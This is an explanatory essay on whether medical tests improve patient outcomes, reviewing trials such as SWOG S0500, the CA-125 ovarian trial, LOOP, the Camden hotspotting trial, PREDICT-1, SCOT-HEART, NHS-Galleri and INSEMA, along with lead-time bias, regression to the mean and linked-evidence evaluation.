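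*Circulating tumor cells and response to chemotherapy in metastatic breast cancer* (Smerage and colleagues, 2014) reports SWOG S0500, a trial that tested whether switching chemotherapy improves survival when a woman's circulating tumor cell count stays high. Of 595 women starting chemotherapy, 319 had high counts. After 21 days, the count had fallen in 165 of them and stayed high in 123, while 31 had no second test. The investigators randomly assigned the 123 to continue the same chemotherapy or switch to a different one. Median survival was 10.7 months for those who continued and 12.5 months for those who switched, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.98).

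The test forecast survival very well, but it did not predict which women would benefit from a given treatment. Median survival was 35 months for women with low counts from the start, 23 months for those whose high counts fell, and 13 months for those whose counts stayed high.

The ASCO Post's *Early Change in Chemotherapy Based on Elevated Circulating Tumor Cells* quotes one of the trial's investigators, Daniel Hayes, who endorsed a remark made at a European meeting: "The technology succeeded, it was the treatment that failed." This may slightly overstate the technology's success, because a doctor needs to know both that the current drug has failed and that another might work. According to the review *Liquid biopsy in metastatic breast cancer*, persistently high counts may identify women whose cancer resists several of the usual drugs, not just the current one. If so, no other available chemotherapy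 would have helped them much more. The trial was also small, so it does not rule out a modest benefit from switching.

*Utilization of Circulating Tumor Cells in the Management of Solid Tumors* describes a later trial, Treat CTCs, that tested a different kind of drug in 63 patients who still had tumour cells in their blood after chemotherapy and surgery. Some of them received trastuzumab, which targets a protein called HER2. The patients' original tumours did not overproduce HER2, but the investigators thought that some of the circulating cells might carry it. They stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show a benefit.

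Doctors can give the same treatment sooner instead of changing it. The protein CA-125 often rises several months before a woman in remission from ovarian cancer has any symptoms of relapse, so many doctors measured it regularly. *Early versus delayed treatment of relapsed ovarian cancer (MRC OV05/EORTC 55955)* (Rustin, van der Burg and colleagues, 2010) tested whether starting treatment when CA-125 rose helped.

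They registered 1,442 women in complete remission and measured their CA-125 every three months, but kept the results from the women and their doctors. When a woman's level exceeded twice the upper limit of normal, the coordinating centre randomly assigned her to early treatment (265 women) or delayed treatment (264 women). Women in the early group learned of the assignment and started chemotherapy within 28 days of the raised measurement. Women in the delayed group carried on without knowing that their level had risen, and started treatment when symptoms or an examination showed a relapse.

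After a median follow-up of 56.9 months, 186 women in the early group and 184 in the delayed group had died. The hazard ratio, which is the death rate with early treatment divided by the rate with delayed treatment, was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.20). The data are therefore compatible with anything from early treatment lowering the death rate by a fifth to raising it by a fifth. Median survival was 25.7 months with early treatment and 27.1 months with delayed treatment.

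Both survival figures start at randomisation, when CA-125 had just risen in both groups. Suppose two women relapse in January and both die two years later. A blood test detects the first woman's relapse in January, while the second woman's is discovered when she has symptoms in June. If survival is measured from discovery, the first woman appears to have lived five months longer, even though early discovery did nothing for her. Researchers call this lead-time bias. Measuring survival from the same starting point in both groups removes it, which is one reason a randomised trial can contradict doctors' impression that early detection helps.

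Coleman notes in *Early Detection and Treatment of Ovarian Cancer Improves Outcome* that quality of life also deteriorated more quickly in the early group. The European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer, which ran the trial with the UK Medical Research Council, titled its 2010 announcement *Delaying chemotherapy can benefit women with relapsed ovarian cancer*. The trial shows that the chemotherapy of the time did not prolong life when women started it a few months earlier, and a better drug could change that result. It does not show that CA-125 is a poor signal of relapse.

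### A response that works in some patients but not in those the test finds

The LOOP trial is harder to interpret because the same response is known to work in other patients. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants, which hinder clotting, greatly reduce the risk of stroke in people diagnosed in ordinary practice. Many other people have the condition without symptoms, often in short episodes that a brief heart tracing would miss.

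Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021), in *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, randomised 6,004 people in Denmark. They were aged 70 to 90, had no known atrial fibrillation, and had at least one other risk factor, such as high blood pressure or diabetes. One in four was assigned a small recorder under the skin that monitored the heart continuously. A physician reviewed its transmissions every day, and the team recommended anticoagulants to anyone with an episode lasting at least six minutes. The other participants had usual care and a yearly interview with a nurse. The results after a median of 64.5 months were:

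| Event | Recorder (1,501) | Usual care (4,503) | Hazard ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation diagnosed | 31.8% | 12.2% | 3.17 (2.81–3.59) |
| Anticoagulant started | 29.7% | 13.1% | 2.72 (2.41–3.08) |
| Stroke or other arterial clot | 4.5% | 5.6% | 0.80 (0.61–1.05) |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% | 1.26 (0.95–1.69) |
| Death from any cause | 11.2% | 11.3% | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

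The early links in the chain held. The recorder found far more atrial fibrillation, and 434 people in that group, 91% of those diagnosed, started an anticoagulant. Only 25 of them later stopped. But the fall in strokes was not statistically significant. The trial's estimates imply that monitoring 100 people for six years would prevent about 1.6 strokes or other clots and cause about 1.2 major bleeds, but the true value of either number could be zero.

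Svendsen and colleagues suspect that the brief episodes found by a recorder carry a lower risk of stroke than the atrial fibrillation that doctors usually see. They cite earlier studies in which the extra risk was concentrated in people with long episodes, which in one study meant longer than 23.5 hours. In LOOP, 67 people in the recorder group had a stroke or other clot, but only 17 of them had it after the recorder found atrial fibrillation, and 15 of those 17 had already started an anticoagulant. The timing of their strokes had no clear relation to the timing of the episodes. *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*, a later analysis of the same trial, found that strokes caused by clots from the heart were relatively rare, so anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation could have prevented only a minority of the strokes in this population.

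A more mundane explanation is that the usual-care group received much of the same treatment. When planning the trial, the investigators assumed that 30% of participants had undetected atrial fibrillation and would have two strokes per 100 person-years without treatment. They expected doctors to diagnose only 3% of the control group. The recorder would therefore detect atrial fibrillation in an extra 27 of every 100 people, who together would have 0.54 strokes a year if untreated. The investigators hoped to prevent 0.35 of these strokes, so the drugs would have had to prevent about 65% of them.

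In practice, the recorder group was only 16.6 percentage points more likely to start an anticoagulant. On the same assumptions:

strokes prevented per 100 person-years = 0.166 × 2 × 0.65 ≈ 0.22

The planned stroke rate in the control group was 1 per 100 person-years, so this would be a reduction of about 22%, close to the 20% that the trial observed. This estimate is rough because people in the control group were diagnosed later, so using 16.6 points understates the gap in time spent on treatment. But it shows that the trial could have produced its disappointing result even if the detected episodes were harmful. The trial was also too small to reliably detect a 20% reduction, because the investigators had designed it to detect one of 35%.

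When Svendsen and colleagues excluded follow-up after people stopped monitoring early, the hazard ratio was 0.75 (0.56–1.00), just reaching statistical significance. Among people with systolic blood pressure of 157 or more, it was 0.51 (0.31–0.83), but the investigators examined many subgroups and treat this result only as a hypothesis. The review *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation* warns against concluding from LOOP that anticoagulants help no one with little atrial fibrillation, because the investigators did not design the trial to compare people with different amounts of it.

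### The programme finds the right people but does not help them

Health systems also use questionnaires and records to flag people at high risk, and then offer them extra support. Gregory Simon and colleagues tested this for suicide prevention in four American health systems (*JAMA*, 2022). They selected adult outpatients who had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm on a depression questionnaire. They randomly assigned almost 19,000 people to usual care alone, or to usual care plus an offer of either care management or online training in skills for coping with distress. Care managers contacted people, assessed their risk and helped them keep up with treatment. Both programmes worked mainly through online messages, and people could decline them.

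Over 18 months, 3.1% of the usual-care group harmed themselves, fatally or not, compared with 3.3% of those offered care management and 3.9% of those offered skills training. The hazard ratio was 1.07 for care management (97.5% confidence interval 0.84–1.37) and 1.29 for skills training (1.02–1.64), so people offered the training did significantly worse than those in usual care. The intervals are wider than the usual 95% because there were two comparisons.

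The questionnaire had identified a group in danger, since about one in 30 of the people receiving usual care harmed themselves within 18 months, but the response did not reduce that risk. The trial does not show whether this was because too few people took up the programmes or because the programmes did not work for those who did. It also does not show that more intensive therapy would fail, since neither programme resembled months of sessions with a therapist.

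A programme in Camden, New Jersey, tried to help patients who were repeatedly admitted to hospital. After discharge, a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them at home, went with them to appointments, and helped them with their medicines and applications for social services. Supporters called this approach "hotspotting" and expected it to save a lot of money because a small number of patients accounted for a large share of health spending. Early reports were encouraging, as patients had far fewer hospital stays after joining than before.

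Amy Finkelstein and colleagues tested the programme in a randomised trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. They enrolled 800 hospital patients with complex medical and social problems who had been in hospital at least one other time in the previous six months. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of patients in the programme had been readmitted, compared with 61.7% of those receiving usual care (adjusted difference 0.82 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −5.97 to 7.61). A before-and-after comparison of the programme's patients alone would have suggested a fall of 38 percentage points, but the control group's admissions fell by a similar amount.

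The reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. The statistician Francis Galton noticed in the 19th century that the children of very tall parents were usually tall, but shorter than their parents. The same happens whenever people are selected for an extreme value that depends partly on chance.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half have a 10% chance of a hospital stay in any six months without help, and the other half have a 30% chance. In the first six months, 50 people from the first half and 150 from the second go into hospital. A programme enrols these 200 but gives them no help. In the next six months, 5 people from the first half and 45 from the second are expected to return to hospital. The proportion with a hospital stay would therefore fall from 100% to 25% even though the programme had no effect.

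If the average and the spread stay the same from one period to the next, and the relationship between the two periods is a straight line, the general formula is:

expected later value = average + *r* × (earlier value − average)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two periods, which is 0 if the earlier value is pure chance and 1 if it repeats exactly. In the example, *r* is 0.0625, so the formula gives 0.20 + 0.0625 × (1 − 0.20), or 25%. When the correlation is lower, the group falls back closer to the average, so a programme that does nothing appears to have a larger effect.

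The selected group's 25% is still higher than the 20% average, so enrolling people after a hospital stay did find those at greater risk. Patients in Camden were also at high risk, with more than 60% back in hospital within six months. But that did not mean home visits could lower their risk, since some of them would probably have needed hospital care even with the visits.

Regression to the mean affects anything doctors measure more than once. For example, people who join a programme because of one very high blood pressure reading will usually have a lower one next time, even if their treatment is useless. A randomised control group solves the problem because its measurements regress too. The Camden trial's confidence interval includes benefits of up to about six percentage points, far below the apparent 38.

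### Chains that held

Abacavir, an HIV drug, causes a severe allergic reaction in some patients, and taking the drug again can then be fatal. People with a gene variant called HLA-B\*5701 are at much higher risk. The PREDICT-1 trial, which Simon Mallal and colleagues published in 2008, randomly assigned 1,956 patients in 19 countries either to take abacavir without a gene test or to have the test first and avoid the drug if they carried the variant. About 5.6% of the patients were carriers.

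Doctors diagnosed a reaction in 7.8% of the patients who had no test beforehand and in 3.4% of those who did, an odds ratio of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.25–0.62). Some of these diagnoses were mistaken, because rashes and fevers have many causes in people with HIV. A skin test confirmed the reaction in 2.7% of the untested group and in nobody in the tested group.

The positive predictive value was only about 48%, so roughly half of the carriers could have taken abacavir safely. This hardly mattered, because doctors could give them another HIV drug. A false alarm did little harm, so the threshold for acting was low, and withholding abacavir was certain to prevent the reaction. The variant is a predictive marker for harm, and doctors only had to decide whether to prescribe abacavir.

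In the SCOT-HEART trial, investigators in Scotland randomly assigned 4,146 patients with stable chest pain to standard care or to standard care plus a CT scan of the coronary arteries, which supply the heart. Within six weeks, treatment plans had changed for 23% of patients in the scan group and 5% in the standard-care group. After five years, 2.3% of the patients offered a scan had died of coronary heart disease or had a non-fatal heart attack, compared with 3.9% of the others (hazard ratio 0.59, 95% confidence interval 0.41–0.84).

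Michelle Williams and colleagues published the ten-year results in *The Lancet* in 2025. The rates were 6.6% with the scan and 8.2% without it (hazard ratio 0.79, 0.63–0.99). The difference came from non-fatal heart attacks, and deaths were similar in the two groups.

The investigators think that preventive drugs, such as statins and aspirin, account for the benefit. A CT scan can detect fatty deposits that have not yet narrowed an artery enough to show up on an exercise test but can still rupture and cause a heart attack. The two groups had about the same number of operations to reopen or bypass arteries, so these cannot explain the difference. Among patients with available data at ten years, 56% of the scan group were taking preventive drugs, compared with 49% of the other group. An earlier analysis also found that heart attacks were about half as common in the scan group once patients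 had had time to start new drugs.

This evidence is indirect because the investigators did not randomise the drugs, and the size of the early effect is hard to explain. Over the first five years, 19.4% of the scan group started a new preventive drug, compared with 14.7% of the standard group. That is 4.7 more people per 100, and the scan group had 1.6 fewer deaths or heart attacks per 100. Even if those 4.7 people had a very high five-year risk of 20% and the drugs cut it by a third, the drugs would prevent only about 0.3 events per 100.

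The rest may come from better matching of drugs to patients. The scan let doctors stop drugs for people with clear arteries and start them for people with disease, so the two groups differed more in who took the drugs than in how many did. Patients who have seen deposits in their own arteries may also be more likely to take their tablets or stop smoking. Chance probably exaggerated the five-year result, and the smaller ten-year effect is easier to believe. On this evidence, preventive treatment is the most plausible explanation for how the scan led to fewer heart attacks, but the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from drugs alone.

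### NHS-Galleri: a chain that nobody has followed to its end

The Galleri blood test looks for a signal in fragments of DNA that many kinds of cancer release into the blood. Its maker, the American company GRAIL, funded a trial in the English health service. The first papers from the trial appeared in September 2026 (Gibbs, 2026, *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*). Investigators took blood from around 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77 at the start, after one year and after two years. They randomly chose half of the volunteers to have their blood tested with Galleri in addition to the usual cancer screening.

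About half of the people with a positive Galleri result turned out to have cancer, and fewer than 0.5% of people without cancer tested positive. But the test was positive in only about one-third of people with cancer. The positive predictive value is about the same as in PREDICT-1, where doctors could respond to a positive result with one simple change of drug. A positive Galleri result instead leads to scans and biopsies, and then to treatment that depends on the cancer and its stage.

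The trial's main aim was to reduce stage III and IV diagnoses among 12 cancer types specified in advance. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, notes that the investigators had hoped for a 20% reduction. Instead, the rate was 3% higher in the tested group. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) gives the rate ratio as 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). This interval rules out a reduction close to 20%.

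Screening detected 1,173 cancers in the Galleri group and 290 in the control group, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*. Including cancers found by other means, the totals were 3,637 and 3,400. The Galleri group had 883 more cancers found by screening but only 237 more overall, so doctors would probably have found about three-quarters of the extra screen-detected cancers during the trial anyway. The remaining 237 might be cancers that the test caught years early, or slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm.

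GRAIL (2026) emphasised stage IV, the most advanced, at which most cancers are incurable. Stage IV diagnoses were 22% lower in the second round of testing and 26% lower in the third. Over the whole trial they were 14% lower, which Levin-Scherz points out was not statistically significant. The whole-trial figure is fairer because the first round of testing brings forward the diagnosis of some stage IV cancers that would otherwise have appeared in the second or third year. This lowers the later counts even if the test prevents no cancers from reaching stage IV.

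If stage IV diagnoses fell and stages III and IV together did not, stage III diagnoses must have risen. Some of those patients may have had cancers that the test caught before they reached stage IV, which could help them. Others may have had stage III cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed only after the trial ended. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, written before the results, questioned how to interpret a stage-based outcome after only three years.

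It is not yet known whether earlier diagnosis in the blood test trial saved lives. Earlier diagnosis did not measurably reduce deaths in the British ovarian trial, so even a clear shift in stage would not have shown that the blood test saves lives. Charles Swanton, one of the blood test trial's leaders, considers its fall in stage IV diagnoses clinically meaningful because the outlook for many cancers is far worse at that stage. *First results announced from trial of blood test for cancer*, from the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, reports his view but adds that confirming a benefit will take longer follow-up, including data on deaths. An editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening.

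## Can a test help or harm when no treatment follows?

Gene testing before abacavir and CT scans for chest pain helped patients because doctors prescribed different drugs afterwards. *Characteristics of good diagnostic studies*, a review by Lijmer, Evers, Bossuyt and colleagues, treats this as the general rule, with the benefit of a test depending on how doctors use the result to start, stop or change treatment. But a biopsy leaves a wound, and an X-ray can frighten or reassure someone, whether or not treatment follows.

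*Test-treatment RCTs are sheep in wolves' clothing* (Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks, 2015) replied to a review of 140 randomised trials of tests. The reviewers had expected tests that changed patients' health to also change how often doctors ordered further tests or treatments, but they found no overall correlation. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks thought many of the trials were probably too small, and pointed out that a better test can change who gets treated without changing how many do. Their main explanation was that the reviewers had assumed tests affect health only by being accurate. A test can also affect health through the procedure itself, the timing of treatment, and what patients and clinicians believe.

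### Harm from the procedure

When surgeons operate on early breast cancer, they want to know whether it has reached the lymph nodes in the armpit. They used to find out by removing most of the nodes, which can leave the arm swollen and numb. In a sentinel node biopsy, they remove only the node or nodes that the tumour drains into first. They treat the rest of the armpit only if those nodes contain cancer.

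Mansel, Fallowfield and colleagues (2006), in *Randomized multicenter trial of sentinel node biopsy versus standard axillary treatment*, randomly assigned 1,031 patients to the biopsy or the standard operation. A year later, 5% of the biopsy group had lymphoedema (swelling caused by poor lymph drainage), compared with 13% of the standard group, and 11% had lost some sensation, compared with 31%. The biopsy group also went home sooner and were no more anxious. A smaller trial of 298 patients, *Morbidity after sentinel lymph node biopsy in primary breast cancer* (2005), found similar benefits for the arm.

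Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues count this as a direct effect of the test. It is also partly an effect of a decision, because surgeons left the other nodes alone only when the biopsy found no cancer. The INSEMA trial in Germany and Austria isolates the harm of a test better, because it compared the biopsy with no armpit surgery. The investigators randomised 5,502 patients with early tumours and no sign of spread on examination. The European Society for Medical Oncology's summary, *Omission of Surgical Axillary Staging Noninferior To Sentinel Lymph Node Biopsy* (2025), reports that after five years, 91.9% of patients without the biopsy were alive and free of invasive cancer, compared with 91.7% of those who had it (hazard ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.14). Patients who skipped the biopsy had less lymphoedema, less pain and more mobile arms, so for them it would have been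 a harm with no measurable gain in disease-free survival.

The biopsy may still be useful to other patients. Cancer returned in the armpit in 1.0% of the INSEMA patients who skipped it and 0.3% of those who had it. A Dutch trial also concluded that some patients could safely skip the biopsy, although 96.6% of those who had it were free of regional recurrence after five years, compared with 94.2% of those who did not (Dela Cruz, *5-year data back omission of sentinel lymph node biopsy*, 2026). In an editorial on INSEMA, the surgeon Monica Morrow warned that doctors without a biopsy result might make worse choices about radiotherapy and drugs for higher-risk patients (summarised in American College of Surgeons, *Omission of Axillary Surgery May Lower Risks of Patient Morbidity*, 2025). The biopsy does much the same harm to the arm in lower-risk and higher-risk patients, but higher-risk patients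 may benefit because the result can guide their treatment.

### Faster results

In patients with chest or abdominal injuries, bedside ultrasound can show fluid from internal bleeding that a physical examination misses. Melniker, Leibner and colleagues (2006), in *Randomized controlled clinical trial of point-of-care, limited ultrasonography for trauma*, randomised 262 patients at two trauma centres to usual care or to care that included this scan. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks report that patients in the ultrasound group reached surgery after an average of 57 minutes, compared with 166 minutes in the usual-care group. JournalFeed's *ED Ultrasound in Trauma Reduces Time to OR* gives medians of 60 and 157 minutes for the same trial. The ultrasound group also had fewer serious complications. Cassella, a resident doctor who reviewed the trial, reports an odds ratio of 0.27 (95% confidence interval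 0.11 to 0.67) for a combined measure that included shock, organ failure and death.

Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks attribute the better outcomes in the ultrasound group mostly to earlier surgery. That group also had far fewer CT scans, but the two researchers think this only reflected doctors' confidence in the ultrasound and did not itself improve anyone's health. A faster test can therefore help patients even if it is no more accurate than the one it replaces.

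Earlier detection cannot help patients without treatment. In the trauma trial, finding the bleeding 109 minutes sooner would not have saved anyone if surgeons had no way to stop it. Measuring CA-125 in women with ovarian cancer brought chemotherapy forward by months, but they lived no longer. The trauma trial is therefore evidence that a test can be useful without being more accurate, but not that it can be useful without an effective response.

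The saved time may not explain the better outcomes. Cassella notes that 41% of eligible patients did not take part, that doctors knew which group each patient was in, and that nobody has proved the "golden hour", the belief that trauma patients do better if they get definitive treatment within an hour. *Emergency surgery for blunt abdominal trauma in polytrauma*, a retrospective study, found that time to surgery did not independently predict death among patients operated on within 180 minutes, and that those operated on within 60 minutes did no better than the rest. Both of the trial's average times to surgery fall within 180 minutes. However, surgeons probably operate first on the patients who are bleeding most, which could hide a benefit of speed, and the study warns against routinely accepting delays.

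### What people believe after a test

*Radiography of the lumbar spine in primary care patients* (Kendrick, Fielding and colleagues, 2001) cites a survey in which 88% of doctors said they requested X-rays for back pain to reassure patients, and 78% to reassure themselves. Kendrick and colleagues tested the effect of these X-rays on 421 English patients who had had back pain for at least six weeks and showed no signs of serious spinal disease. They randomly assigned half to have an X-ray in addition to usual care.

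After three months, the patients assigned to an X-ray were 26% more likely to report still having back pain (95% confidence interval 0% to 60%). They rated their overall health lower and were 62% more likely to have gone back to their doctor. Both groups received similar drugs, physiotherapy and referrals, so differences in treatment do not explain the result. Kendrick and colleagues suggest that having an X-ray reinforces patients' belief that they are unwell, which may lead them to report more pain and limit their activities.

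Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, that the X-rays revealed harmless abnormalities and gave patients a reason for their pain. The trial's data count against this. About a third of the X-rays were normal, and patients with normal X-rays had the same median disability score at three months as those with abnormal ones. If the X-rays did make patients feel worse, having one seems to have mattered more than the result.

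The evidence that X-rays caused harm is fairly weak. The lower end of the confidence interval is exactly 1.00, the difference in pain was no longer significant at nine months, and the patients knew whether they had been sent for an X-ray when nurses asked them about their pain. A smaller British trial found that X-rays slightly improved psychological wellbeing. Kendrick and colleagues show more convincingly that X-rays did not help their patients' backs.

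Even so, about 80% of patients in both groups said they would choose to have an X-ray, and at nine months the X-ray group were more satisfied with their care. Kendrick and colleagues wonder whether a diagnosis, or at least an adequate explanation, becomes more important to people the longer their pain lasts. They still advise doctors to avoid routine X-rays and find other ways to satisfy patients.

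Two other trials that Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe show that the experience of testing can affect patients. In one, some women could watch on a screen while a doctor examined the inside of their womb with a camera. They were more anxious and less optimistic about treatment than women who had the same examination without seeing the screen, but they coped better with the discomfort. In the other, patients with chest pain who went to a specialist unit later reported better health than those assessed in an emergency department, even though both groups had equivalent treatment and similar rates of heart problems. Patients may have felt better because they thought the specialists had been thorough. Doctors also recognise such effects from practice. In *The influence of medical testing on patients’ health*, all 43 gynaecologists and trainees in a set of focus groups could give examples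 of tests affecting patients in ways other than by guiding treatment, though this does not show how large the effects are.

### Knowing for its own sake

Some people want to know what is wrong with them even if nobody can do anything about it. Asch, Patton and Hershey (1990), in *Knowing for the Sake of Knowing*, added this wish to the model of testing thresholds. They measured a test's prognostic information by how far the test can be expected to shift the probability of disease.

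A positive result raises the probability and a negative one lowers it, and on average these changes cancel out. One way to get a useful measure is to ignore the direction and average the size of the change. For a test with two possible results, this gives:

average change = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here *p* is the probability of disease before the test. The invented screening test, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, changes that probability by an average of 3.3 percentage points if *p* is 2% and 42.5 points if *p* is 50%. People who are already nearly sure whether they have the disease therefore learn little from the test on average.

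With the original treatment, a patient who has a 50% chance of the disease is above the range in which testing is worthwhile, so a doctor should treat without testing. But the test would tell this patient a great deal, and if the patient values that knowledge enough, it makes sense to test and then treat whatever the result. Asch and colleagues add this zone to the usual three (withhold, test, and treat), along with another in which it makes sense to test and then withhold treatment whatever the result. With the invented test, few people would be in this second zone, because the probability would have to be below 0.4%, where the average change is less than 0.7 points. But if a disease has no treatment, every test for it belongs in this zone.

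Asch and colleagues illustrate the model with a blood test for lupus, an autoimmune disease. The test misses many cases, but people without lupus rarely test positive. A doctor who already suspects lupus may order it because a positive result would make the diagnosis almost certain, even if a negative one would not change the patient's care.

The same model explains why people sometimes refuse a test, since someone who dreads bad news may put a negative value on knowing. Good's proof that free information cannot hurt doesn't apply to this person, because it assumes that the value of an outcome depends on the patient's condition and the action taken, not on what the patient believes.

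Huntington's disease, an inherited disease that progressively damages the brain, is a well-studied case. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, the level of risk at which a test is most informative. No approved drug slows the disease. *Exploring mutation carriers’ preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions*, a qualitative interview study, reports that planning their lives and ending the uncertainty are two important reasons people at risk take the test. It adds that those who learn they carry the mutation then face a new uncertainty about when symptoms will begin and how fast they will get worse.

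*The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) followed 135 people in a Canadian testing programme for a year. The results lowered the estimated risk for 58 of them, raised it for 37 and left it unchanged for 40. People whose estimated risk fell were less distressed at every follow-up than before the test. Those whose risk rose were not significantly worse at any follow-up, and their distress and depression fell slightly over the year. The group whose risk had not changed reported lower wellbeing than at the start. After 12 months, this group was more depressed and had lower wellbeing than either of the other two.

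This suggests that bad news can be easier to live with than continued uncertainty, at least for people like these, who had all volunteered for testing and received counselling before and after it. The comparison with the no-change group only just reached significance (P ≤ 0.049), and that group may have differed from the others in ways besides its results.

The findings would be a poor guide to screening the public for an untreatable disease. The hypothetical test gives about 14 negative results for every positive one, and most of the positive results are wrong. Screening would do more harm than good if the distress from an average positive result were more than about 14 times the comfort from an average negative one. That could easily happen, because people who had never worried about the disease would gain little from learning that they probably don't have it.

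The claim that accurate detection needs an effective response still holds if "response" covers any decision that someone makes because of a result. A person who learns that they carry the Huntington's mutation might decide not to have children, or to retire early. Someone with a negative result might choose differently, so the test has value for the same reason as one that guides treatment. If "response" also covered feelings, the claim would be empty, because every effect of a result would count as a response. Relief and distress therefore have to be counted separately. Wiggins and colleagues measured mood but not plans, so their study can't show how much of the benefit came from better decisions.

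A treatment may soon give people at risk of Huntington's another reason to take the test. According to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*, American regulators are due to decide by 1 May 2027 whether to approve a gene therapy that could become the first approved treatment designed to slow the disease.

### Is accuracy necessary?

Fryback and Thornbury hold that accuracy is necessary for a scan to benefit patients, while Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues write that better accuracy is "not always a necessary prerequisite". These positions are closer than they seem, because a test that helps by guiding decisions needs some accuracy but doesn't always need more than its rival. The bedside ultrasound did not have to be more accurate than the tests it competed with, but if its readings had been random, surgeons would have operated on people who were not bleeding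 and failed to operate on others who were.

The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as a benefit of a test. Fryback and Thornbury asked what the information in an image does for the patient. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues compare whole testing strategies, so they also count the wound, the wait and the reassurance. A fake scan that gave random results might comfort some patients, which would be a benefit under the broader definition but not a benefit of the scan's information.

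Both definitions have a cost. Someone who uses the narrow one could overlook swollen arms, and someone who uses the broad one could recommend a useless test because patients like it. It is safer to add up the effects separately:

net effect of a test = effect of the decisions it changes + effect of the procedure + effect of being tested and of knowing the result

Without an effective response, a test can help only through how people feel about being tested or knowing the result. That benefit has to outweigh any harm from the procedure for the test to be worthwhile. The procedure can also cause harm when the test is of an AI model.

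## What evidence shows that a test improves outcomes?

The most direct evidence comes from trials that randomly assign people to different tests and follow them through treatment, as in the trials of abacavir and of CT scans for chest pain. Most tests have never had such a trial. Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, compared the guidance of seven organisations that advise health systems on which tests are worth using. All seven prefer evidence from these randomised trials and agree that accuracy alone does not establish a benefit, but five note that the trials are uncommon. The organisations do not agree on how to assess a test without a trial. Germany's institute sometimes commissions new research, while others piece together existing studies.

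Lord, Irwig and Bossuyt (2009), in *Using the Principles of Randomized Controlled Trial Design to Guide Test Evaluation*, also regard a long-term trial as ideal in principle. They use the logic of trial design to work out what evidence a particular test needs, which is sometimes much less than a trial.

### When accuracy is enough

In a 2006 article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Lord, Irwig and Simes asked when measuring a test's sensitivity and specificity is enough to evaluate it. Suppose trials have shown that a treatment helps patients diagnosed with an existing test, and a new test finds the same patients but is safer or gives fewer false positives. The treatment should work as well as before, because doctors are giving it to the same ill people. The only changes are a lower risk from the procedure or fewer healthy people treated by mistake. Evidence on accuracy and safety is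 then enough to show that the new test is better.

This argument requires the two tests to find the same people, which equal sensitivity does not guarantee. Two tests that each detect 90 of 100 ill people might detect the same 90. But if their mistakes were unrelated, 81 people would test positive on both, and each test would detect nine whom the other missed. The nine detected only by the new test might have a different form of the disease. Investigators have to give both tests to the same people to learn how many cases both detect, because separate studies would show only that each test had a sensitivity of 90%.

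A more sensitive test finds extra cases, and the treatment trials may not have included similar patients. Staub, Lord and colleagues, in *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, give the example of blood clots in the lungs, where CT angiography picks up milder disease than the older ventilation-perfusion scan. They note that doctors who apply the old treatment evidence to the extra cases assume that treatment lowers risk by the same proportion as in the trials, and that these patients' risk without treatment is high enough for the benefit to outweigh the harms.

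The first assumption can hold while the second fails. In the invented screening programme, treatment cut the risk of death by a quarter but killed 0.5% of the people who took it. If a more sensitive test found extra patients whose untreated risk was only 1%, treatment would save 0.25% of them and kill 0.5%. Something similar may have happened in the LOOP trial, if the brief episodes of atrial fibrillation carried little risk of stroke.

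Lord, Irwig and Simes advise waiting for a trial of treatment in the extra cases a new test detects, unless doctors have good reason to think these cases are like those the old test detects or respond to treatment in the same way. Such a trial would randomise patients to treatments instead of tests and could be far smaller than a trial of the test itself.

### Linking separate studies

Evaluators use linked evidence to infer a test's effect on health. They combine studies of the test's accuracy, studies of how its results change doctors' decisions, and trials of the treatment that follows. In the formula for net deaths averted, for example, an accuracy study supplies the number of true positives, a study of doctors' decisions supplies the share acted on, and a treatment trial supplies the deaths averted per case treated.

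Linking the studies requires assuming that the people in the treatment trials are much the same as those who will be treated on the basis of the new test, which Australian guidelines call transferability. Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee, which advises on public funding, adopted the linked evidence approach in 2005. Merlin, Lehman and colleagues (2013), in *The "linked evidence approach" to assess medical tests*, reviewed 89 evaluations that the committee considered between then and 2012. Of these, 96% used linked evidence, with 61% following the links through to the effect of treatment and 35% stopping at the change in doctors' decisions. Evaluators usually stopped there because the test found the same kind of patients as before and the treatment was already known to work.

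The evaluators reported difficulties in 22 of the 89 cases. The most common difficulty was the lack of a good reference standard, which made the test's accuracy uncertain. In four cases, the new test was more accurate than the old one, but the evaluators could not tell whether treatment would help the extra patients it detected. Three of the seven evaluations of "rule-out" tests, which doctors use to exclude a disease, also had difficulties. A patient with a negative result may then receive any of dozens of other diagnoses and treatments, and collecting evidence on all of them is impractical.

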